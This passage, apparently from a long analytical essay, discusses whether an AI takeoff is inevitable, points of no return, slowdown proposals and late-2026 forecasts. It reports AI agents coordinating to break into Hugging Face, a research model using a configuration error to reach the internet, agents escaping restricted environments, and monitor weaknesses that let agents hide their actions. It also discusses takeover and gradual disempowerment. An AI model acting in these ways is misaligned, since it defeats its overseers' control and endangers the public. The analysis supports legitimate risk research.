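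Events so far fit this pattern. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* notes that in 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, while the number of long-distance truck drivers was slightly higher than a decade earlier. Overall employment had not changed much, and productivity growth was good but unremarkable. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* attributes weak productivity growth mainly to the slow spread of innovations between firms rather than to a lack of innovation at the leading ones. If that is right, much better AI at a few companies would raise output little until other firms adopted it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk by a co-writer of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

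How AI spreads today is only a partial guide to the future, because today's AI still needs human help with much of its work. An AI that could replace a whole worker would spread more easily than one that requires firms to redesign jobs. Even so, Davidson guessed that AI would take about ten years to spread through the economy. If the seventeen-month software phase fell within that decade, it would take up about a seventh of the time.

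A ten-year economic transition might not give people more time to deal with the dangers. An AI doesn't need factories or changes in working habits to attack computer networks. Chan and colleagues also point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. The most serious risks could therefore arrive during the seventeen months, when most of the economy had changed little.

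## What it would mean to call the transition inevitable before it happens

Some writers think it is already too late to prevent a takeoff, whether short or long, but they use "inevitable" and similar words for claims of very different strength.

### Four claims that share a word

The narrowest claim of inevitability is that a takeoff is certain within a model. Li and colleagues prove this for a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random times. An explosion happens with probability 1 if the returns ratio *r* is above 1, and is impossible if *r* is 1 or less, so luck affects only the date. The certainty depends on knowing *r*, though. When Li and colleagues let *r* vary in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate for one subfield of AI research, using a distribution whose shape they chose for illustration, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is 74%.

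People also call a takeoff inevitable when they mean it will happen unless someone acts. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is close to this sense, because it assumes nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a forecast can be correct even if preventing the outcome would be easy.

The claim that nobody could prevent a takeoff, even if every government and company acted together, is much stronger than the claim that no single company or state could. Writers often give evidence that one company could not prevent one and then conclude that nobody could.

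### A definition with a group, a deadline and a probability

A more precise definition names the group. An outcome is inevitable at a date *t*, for a group *G*, if it would follow with at least a stated probability *p* whatever the group did from then on. For a takeoff that completes by a deadline *T*, this means

min over *a* of P(completion by *T* | *G* does *a* from date *t*) ≥ *p*,

where *a* stands for any course of action open to the group. The left-hand side is the lowest chance of completion that the group could achieve if prevention were its only aim. Commitment, for that group, is the first date on which the inequality holds.

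The deadline matters because a six-week delay could prevent completion by a particular January without affecting completion by 2100. The probability matters because almost nothing in politics or research is certain. If *p* is 95%, up to one in twenty outcomes that count as inevitable will not happen, perhaps because researchers meet an unexpected technical barrier.

The definition covers everything the group could do, including things it doesn't want to do. Overlooking this is the mistake in the lazy argument, which ancient philosophers discussed and Cicero records in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, the argument goes, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to call the doctor as well as to recover. Similarly, a takeoff might be almost certain because AI companies are almost certain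 to keep building more capable systems, but it wouldn't be inevitable for them, because it would still depend on what they did.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem considers a historical event necessary to the extent that it would have followed from many different starting conditions, and contingent to the extent that small differences would have changed it. The definition above applies a similar test to a group's choices. So a takeoff could happen without having been inevitable beforehand.

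An invented example shows how the answer depends on the group. Suppose that in January 2027 four laboratories each have a 70% chance of completing a takeoff by the end of 2030, independently of one another, and that the threshold *p* is 95%. If one laboratory closes, the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

The takeoff is therefore inevitable for that laboratory. If all four close, smaller firms hire their staff and have a 40% chance of finishing in time. A coalition of governments could close those firms too, which leaves a 10% chance that a secret project succeeds. Suppose also that chips and expertise spread over the next two years, so that each group's best effort achieves less. The table gives the lowest chance of completion that each group could bring about:

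| Date | One laboratory | All four laboratories | Coalition of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 97% | 40% | 10% |
| January 2028 | 98% | 96% | 30% |
| January 2029 | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Commitment has occurred by January 2027 for the single laboratory, by January 2028 for the four laboratories together, and by January 2029 for the governments. In the first year, the director of any one laboratory could truthfully say that closing it would make almost no difference, but the four directors together could cut the chance of the transition from 99% to 40%.

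Commitment can never come earlier for a coalition than for a laboratory under its authority, whatever numbers the example uses. The coalition can make the laboratory do anything the laboratory could have chosen for itself, and can do other things as well, so the lowest chance of the transition it can achieve is no higher than the laboratory's. This assumes that the coalition can act as one. Governments that cannot agree, or cannot enforce what they agree, have fewer options than their formal powers suggest.

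### The argument that competition defeats any ban

In 1993 Vinge made the strongest claim, that nobody could prevent the transition. He allowed that machine intelligence might prove impossible, or might need far more computing power than engineers could supply. But he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

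That is a good reason for one country to doubt the value of a ban that binds only itself. It is a weaker reason to think all governments together would fail, because the argument depends on a "someone else" outside the agreement. If every state had joined, some government or company would have to cheat and avoid detection until it finished. Vinge doesn't explain why it would succeed.

Cheating may be harder than he supposed if the most advanced work depends on a few large data centres. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, ways to pause particular research workloads, and tools for verifying compliance with agreements. These measures might become less effective as software improves. If software halved the computing power needed for a given result every 4.5 months, the rate used in the seventeen-month calculation, a training run that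 fills a large data centre today would need about a thousandth of the chips in less than four years. An agreement would then become steadily easier to evade unless it restricted research on efficiency as well as the largest training runs.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, revived Vinge's argument in November 2026. Smith takes no firm position on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but he thinks that if it is, it will happen, and that slowing down would only postpone it. He estimates that if companies halved the rate of AI progress, an explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037 and one due in 2028 would come in 2030. He is a little more optimistic than Vinge because he thinks frightened governments could slow AI progress, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely.

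Smith's dates follow from arithmetic, because halving the speed doubles the time left. A slowdown therefore adds the least time when the explosion is nearest, which is also when people are most likely to be frightened enough to demand one. But the arithmetic applies only to a policy that slows every kind of progress equally and stops none of it, not to a rule that stops AI from working on its own successors while people continue to improve it by other means. Smith relies mainly on Vinge for the claim that a complete halt is impossible, so his essay adds little evidence that all governments together would fail.

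Smith also argues that preventing an intelligence explosion might not achieve much. He expects that AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress continues at its present steady rate, which would be a takeoff without an explosion. Preventing the whole transition would require stopping ordinary progress too, which is much harder than preventing a sudden acceleration.

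### What those who call it a choice are claiming

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that summer. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately had coordinated and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

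Amodei's plan has three steps, and each requires a larger group than the last. A single company can admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to its employees'. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and some forms of coordination raise legal problems that only governments can solve. Global limits require agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thus treats the pace of AI as something Anthropic cannot control but a larger group might.

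Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't.

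None of these reasons shows that a worldwide pause is impossible. The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves them out, and the other two are reasons not to want one. Mowshowitz objects similarly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reads "infeasible" as referring to an American pause that China doesn't join, and thinks the American lead is large enough to make even such a pause manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters.

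Smith and Amodei could disagree about the value of a slowdown even if they agreed on how much time it would add. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Smith thinks a few extra years before an explosion would not help much, because safety research would fall behind as soon as it began. Their dispute is therefore partly about whether people can influence what a takeoff leads to. Vinge thought the event itself was unavoidable, but he accepted that people can influence its outcome to some extent. He compared them to someone who starts an avalanche and can partly choose how it begins.

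Others want to prevent superintelligence altogether. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The article also describes continuing warnings from industry employees who fear their newest models are already reaching that point.

Heads of government have been less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei gave China some reason to think so. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and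 its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto concludes that a slowdown won't happen. He may be right, but the two governments could still change their minds, so their refusal makes a takeoff more likely but not inevitable for them.

### How the pauses of 2026 ended

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their most advanced work in the autumn of 2026, which is some direct evidence of what one company can do.

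OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

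The pause led to repairs, but outsiders could not confirm that they were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used in practice, but they had not verified this.

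Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the delay. The delay was still in effect in early December, and he said Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

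These episodes show that a leading company can stop briefly despite competition, but they are poor evidence that a company could prevent a takeoff. Both companies planned to resume, and neither could make its rivals stop. Six weeks is about 8% of the seventeen months that Chan and colleagues calculate for the main part of an explosion, and 11 days is about 2%. The episodes also don't test what governments could do, because neither company was obeying a law or an agreement.

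They also provide some evidence that restraint puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI describes a "real competitive cost" from its pause and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new advanced model can help build its successors, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

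Even a short waiting period of this kind could rule out a singularity, because it is a fixed delay of the sort that removes the singularity from Li and colleagues' model. If the wait were the only delay and *r* were 1.386, going from a millionfold improvement to a trillionfold one would in the long run take about a month with a 14-day wait, four months with a 60-day wait and six months with a 90-day wait. A takeoff with a 14-day wait would still be too fast for most governments. Any such wait would also have to apply to every leading developer.

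### Turning an explosion into steady growth

In the same model, an explosion is certain whenever *r* is above 1, assuming that all AI labour goes into making AI more capable. Li and colleagues also examine how people could prevent one by diverting some of that labour to other work, such as safety research, oversight or medicine.

Diverting a constant share of labour away from research only postpones the explosion. If that share is θ, the wait until capability becomes infinite grows by a factor of (1 − θ)^(−λ), where λ measures the returns to research labour. With λ at 1.40, diverting half of the labour makes the wait 2.6 times as long.

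A growing share can remove the explosion altogether. Let *x* be capability as a multiple of its starting level, and suppose that the share left for capabilities research falls as *x*^(−γ). The AI workforce still grows in proportion to *x*, but the part that works on capabilities grows only as *x*^(1−γ). The excess exponent, which was λ − β, becomes

λ(1 − γ) − β.

This is zero when γ = 1 − β/λ = 1 − 1/*r*, and growth is then exponential. If γ is any higher, growth is slower than exponential. For *r* = 1.386, the critical value of γ is 0.279. The share left for capabilities research at 10 times the starting level is then 10^(−0.279), or 53%, so people must have diverted 47% by that point. At 1,000 times the starting level, they must have diverted 85%.

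The table compares these policies, using the growth equation with the same illustrative starting rate as before:

| Share of AI labour diverted | Time to 1,000 times the starting level | Time until capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 months | 16.65 months |
| Always 50% | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Always 85% | 18 years | 20 years |
| Rising: 47% at 10 times, 85% at 1,000 times | 3 years 9 months | Never |

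The rising share prevents an explosion in the mathematical sense, but capability still grows a thousandfold in less than four years. A constant 85% doesn't prevent an explosion, but it gives people far more time, so a government that wanted time to respond would prefer it, at least for the first two decades.

Both policies would be difficult in practice, partly because the required share depends on *r*, which nobody knows well. If *r* were 1.9, people would have to divert 66% of AI labour at 10 times the starting level and 96% at 1,000 times, so a rule designed for an *r* of 1.386 would fail. The model also treats all AI research as one workforce. If one company diverted its labour and its rivals didn't, the rivals' research could still explode. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work is a small version of the policy that uses human labour, and it has the same limitation. The diversion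 result therefore shows that an explosion need not be inevitable for a group that controls all the research, even when *r* is above 1.

Li and colleagues point out that preventing an explosion doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up. In a separate model, they assume that a fixed share of AI labour works on oversight, which has its own returns and its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. If oversight has a smaller excess exponent than capability, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero during the explosion, however large the fixed share. If its excess exponent is larger, oversight grows faster than capability. Smith predicts that safety research would be left behind, as in the first case, but he gives no estimate of its returns that would rule out the second.

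### How belief in inevitability can help to cause a takeoff

What companies and governments expect of each other affects what they do. Suppose, in another invented example, that two companies each choose whether to race or hold back, and that each values the possible results as follows:

| The company's choice | Value if the rival holds back | Value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 0 |
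| Race | 60 | 20 |

Both companies would most like to hold back together. But if a company thinks its rival will race with probability *q*, it does better by holding back only if

100(1 − *q*) > 60(1 − *q*) + 20*q*,

which means that *q* must be below two-thirds. If both companies think a race is more likely than that, both race, and each sees its prediction come true. If both think it less likely, both hold back, and that prediction comes true as well. The technology and the companies' preferences are identical in the two cases. Someone who persuaded both companies that a takeoff was coming whatever they did could therefore help to cause it.

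If racing alone were worth 120 instead of 60, each company would race whatever it expected the other to do, and reassurance would achieve nothing without a binding agreement. Public statements suggest that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves in the original situation, where racing alone is worth 60. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build AI safely. Such statements are easy to make, and neither company has yet had to act on them.

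The belief can spread through arguments like Vinge's, that a ban only ensures that someone else gets the technology first. A reader who accepts this has a reason to try to get it first. Trump's remark about winning follows the same reasoning. A leading position helps Anthropic influence its rivals' safety practices, but Amodei admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing itself. It is unknown how much of the race comes from such beliefs, because companies would compete for customers and investors even if nobody expected an explosion.

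Believing that a takeoff is inevitable can also slow or stop it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival first if it expects that rival to gain a decisive military lead from an intelligence explosion, and such a conflict could stop the research. Amodei called for a slowdown because he feared that AI was about to start improving itself out of control, and even Smith thinks that enough fear could produce one. The expectation of a takeoff could speed up the race or slow it down, depending largely on whether the people who hold it think others would stop too.

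## The view that the outcome is settled before the transition is complete

People who hope to influence a takeoff could lose the chance to do so long before it finishes. Kokotajlo argued this in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. At the time, he often heard people plan their careers around the date of an AI takeover. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years might spend the next six on a doctorate, but that would be too late if the chance to do anything useful ends after five. He wrote that people should instead plan around the *point of no return*, the date when those trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He thought it might come years before anyone deployed superhuman AI.

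### Three ways to be too late

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to *align* it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), and other developers will soon have similar agents. There is too little time to convince those developers of the danger, so they will release unaligned systems, which people can oppose only with another unaligned system. The AIs might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled before they begin.

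In another scenario, weaker, narrower systems spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do. The industry makes so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it down or keep AI out of positions of power. People then wish they had done more safety research, or built a political movement, while the opposition was weaker.

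In the last scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion. The factions with the most money and data use it until public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people who worry about AI might fall apart or become worse at finding the truth.

These scenarios put the point of no return at very different stages. The isolated agent is already superhuman, so by Bostrom's measure the takeoff is well under way. The persuasion scenario could happen before the takeoff starts by any of the usual measures, since its AI might be unable to do even a fifth of cognitive work. The scenarios also differ in how permanent the obstacle is. Once rivals can build a dangerous system, that ability is hard to take away, whereas political opposition can weaken. In 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking for slower progress, which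 the economic scenario doesn't anticipate. The scenarios based on politics must therefore also assume that opinion won't change until it is too late.

Kokotajlo supports his argument with a remark by Ord about threats to humanity's survival. Ord gives the example of climate change, whose effects arrive so late that people could pass the point of no return well before the worst of them. He concludes that people should focus on when they can still act rather than on when the disaster happens.

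The outcome can still be open after a point of no return has passed. Suppose a small charity works on AI policy, but the chance of a disastrous takeoff is now 50% whatever the charity does. Conversely, a takeoff might be certain to finish while governments could still affect whether the resulting AI was safe.

### Unable to switch AI off, or unwilling

*AI timelines and points of no return*, a later forum essay by Gabriel Alfour, distinguishes two such points. The *hard* point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people could still turn them off but won't, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, international rivalry or even people's romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first, that it is about as difficult to recover from as the hard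 point, and that people pay it too little attention.

After the hard point, an attempt to shut AI down would fail. After the soft point but before the hard one, an attempt would succeed, though nobody with the power to make one does. Governments in that position have not reached commitment, because they could still choose to act. But a campaign group that cannot change those governments' minds may have passed its own point of no return.

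Alfour's essay describes the soft point as a lack of geopolitical will, and one reader objected that will can return. The reader suggested that China's leader might decide superintelligence had to be stopped and demand negotiations under the threat of nuclear war, or that voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that opposed it. Alfour replied that he meant governments would have no independent will left, not merely that they lacked interest at present. That answers the objection but makes the soft point harder to identify, because a government captured by AI interests may behave exactly like an uninterested one until there is a crisis.

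Another reader mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. This is a small example of attachment making people unwilling to switch AI off, but it involved only one company and one product. OpenAI's 11-day training pause shows that it was still willing to interrupt even its most important work, despite its commercial interests.

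### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose influence to AI without any decisive moment. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI fills these roles, people lose the leverage that this dependence gave them. They may keep formal powers such as the vote, but institutions have less reason to respond to them.

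When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes can make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI tried to seize power. Making each AI obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because owners who face competition would still have reasons to replace people.

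Workers' hold over the state would weaken gradually, so it would be hard to say in which year they lost it. For example, if the state's income from taxing wages fell by 10% a year as AI took over paid work, less than half would remain after seven years and less than a tenth after 22.

Retired people are a partial counterexample to the argument. They do little paid work, but they vote and states still pay their pensions. However, their societies depend on other people's work, so they are weak evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's work. The length of the takeoff matters too. If a software explosion ended long before the economy had adjusted to it, much of the gradual loss would still lie ahead. This route therefore matters most in a long takeoff, or in the years after a short one if people survive it with some control.

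### When AI no longer needs human labour

As long as AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, people can threaten to withhold their work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when that dependence would end. Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems that, together with the mines, factories and robots they operate, can keep increasing their own numbers without any human physical or mental work. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair their equipment, keep the power on, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. Cotra thinks AI would need this ability to drive humanity extinct.

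She thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet, and that better AI could fix it. Lee thinks their hands, energy efficiency and durability are also far behind those of the human body. He points to a company whose simple delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. He expects that even with a good prototype, producing 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

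If companies make 10,000 humanoid robots a year now and double their output annually, they will have made 100 million after 13 to 14 years. If Cotra's forecast depended on reaching that total in ten years, output would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, and the robots would have to last. Her forecast also allows for a different route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and develop small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. The number of humanoid robots would then matter much less.

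Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies have a financial incentive to train AI on this work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker versions may be more relevant to policy. In one such version, an AI population might need only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions, but he expects AI to be able to direct a society this way at least a decade before robots can do everything people do.

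Cotra's example shows why people could lose control while AI still needed their labour. A strike works only if enough people join it, and AI systems in charge of a society could use pay, threats or deception to keep people working. AI self-sufficiency would not necessarily mean a loss of control, because people could own and direct machines that don't need their labour. Self-sufficiency would remove one source of human influence, but the point of no return could come before or after it.

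### Whether a gradual loss has a date

Kokotajlo acknowledged in his post that influence might disappear over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. A reader objected in a comment that this was the underlying reality and that he had treated it as an afterthought. An AI takeover could happen on a definite day, but the point of no return depends on which actions people have in mind.

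The reader compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. A dropped ball gains about 9.8 metres per second every second, so a net that can hold a ball moving at 10 metres per second has to catch it within about one second, and a net that can hold it at 20 has about two. The deadline depends on the strength of the net, and nothing happens to the ball when the deadline passes. The reader also thought a pessimist should place much of the loss in the past, for example at the founding of OpenAI.

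Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a particular group, and that he meant loss to be measured from the group's current influence. On that definition, earlier losses don't count, and the point comes when the group has lost most of the influence it has now.

A simple curve shows how much depends on the meaning of "most". Let *I* be a group's influence as a share of what it has today, and suppose that it halves every year:

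*I*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*).

Influence then falls to a share *q* after log₂(1/*q*) years. For comparison, suppose another group's influence stays almost constant for more than two years and then collapses:

*I*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(10(*t*−3))).

The table gives the date of the point of no return for four thresholds:

| Share of today's influence that remains | Influence halves every year | Influence collapses around year 3 |
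|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10% | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 1% | 6 years 8 months | 3 years 6 months |

The choice of threshold moves the date by more than six years on the steadily declining curve and by about eight months on the collapsing curve. A single date is therefore a reasonable approximation if people lose influence quickly, as they might in a short takeoff. If they lose it through gradual disempowerment, the date mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

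Kokotajlo's comparison with present influence has another problem if "now" means the day the question is asked. On the halving curve, a group is always 3 years and 4 months from losing 90% of its current influence. It would get the same answer five years later, when it had only 3% of its original influence. The point of no return gets closer only if the group compares its current influence with its influence on a fixed date.

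A definition of the point of no return also has to specify which actions count as possible. Another commenter pointed out that someone could in principle always sit down and type out the code for a safe AI. If every physically possible action counts, the point of no return hardly ever arrives. A useful definition must include only actions that the group could actually discover and carry out, so the date depends on the group's knowledge and skill as well as on the AI.

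Mowshowitz accepts that the loss will probably be gradual but still finds the idea of a point of no return useful. He defines it as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. This test is stricter than Kokotajlo's because it covers everyone's decisions, not just those of people trying to reduce the risk.

### How near the point seemed in late 2026

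In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, as people are now, and that a US president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense is close to Alfour's hard point, so Kokotajlo's point of no return could come even earlier.

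Christiano also saw a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months, although he placed much of the risk further away. The shorter period isn't a precise estimate. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as giving a range of 6 to 18 months in the second lecture. He gave probabilities in the interview published by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. They apply to different events and conditions:

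| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Next year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
| AI takeover | Next year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them significantly |
| Superintelligence | Next year | About one in three | Development continues on its current path and does not slow |
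| AI takeover | None stated | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

The last estimate comes from the first lecture. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, takes it to cover the next three years, but Christiano didn't specify a period. He hopes the true chance is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest route, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He said no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could settle the number, so every estimate is a subjective opinion. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

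One of Christiano's main concerns is that companies could lose the ability to slow down during an intelligence explosion. If a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods for making it. As Patel summarises the argument, China could steal a superintelligence partway through the explosion, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. For those companies, the theft would be close to a point of no return with a specific date, and would leave them in much the same position as the company with the isolated agent in Kokotajlo's scenario. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

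In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz agrees that a theft would greatly reduce a company's freedom to act, but he thinks people worry too much about rivals simply catching up, even during a long pause. He also questions how final an attempted takeover would be. Christiano fears that people could struggle to recover if something like the Hugging Face attack happened with a much more capable AI. Mowshowitz considers that possible, but thinks the AI might lose interest once it got its reward, or people might notice the problem before it became irreversible.

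According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that some people use that phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity would pass the full point of no return in 2027.

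In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. He rejected the host's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead by then. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a large software-driven intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil thought there was too little evidence that AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed supply of computing power.

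The agreement among the more worried forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because Christiano, Lifland and Kokotajlo all relied partly on METR's study of Anthropic. Christiano also gave weight to AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and he expects machine learning research to benefit similarly.

Prakash Narayanan held that the point of no return was economic and had passed months earlier, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*. That could be true even if Erdil is right, since without an intelligence explosion an economy might still become too dependent on AI to give it up.

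## Whether anyone could recognise the transition in time

In late 2026, forecasters who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether the point of no return was years away, months away or already past. This disagreement makes it doubtful that anyone would recognise a takeoff as inevitable in time to respond. Observers might lack the data they need, or have it and hesitate to act on it.

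### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people would hesitate. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people in a group check how the others are reacting while everyone is trying to look calm.

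People leave a building when they hear a fire alarm, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky thinks this is because an alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He expected no event to do the same for AGI. If he is right, better measurements would not be enough to make people act, because they would add evidence without creating common knowledge.

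Yudkowsky also criticised the plan of waiting for a clear signal before working on AI safety. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the AI safety institute where he worked, quotes his prediction that those who wait will at best act too late to help much, and on average will "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

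Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that fire alarms are the wrong way to think about the public conversation on AGI, since people often respond to dangers without an alarm. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. The reader suggested that society could likewise choose an AI milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it.

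The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to a fire alarm for some people. Amodei publicly cited it as a reason to slow down, which suggests that a dramatic event can overcome the fear of looking foolish. But it did not lead to general agreement, and President Trump still rejected a slowdown.

Another reader described a separate difficulty. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. If AGI depended on a single breakthrough of this kind, even a perfect forecaster would have no warning. Advance recognition is possible only if something observable, such as the speed of progress, changes as the event approaches.

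### How soon an ideal observer could detect acceleration

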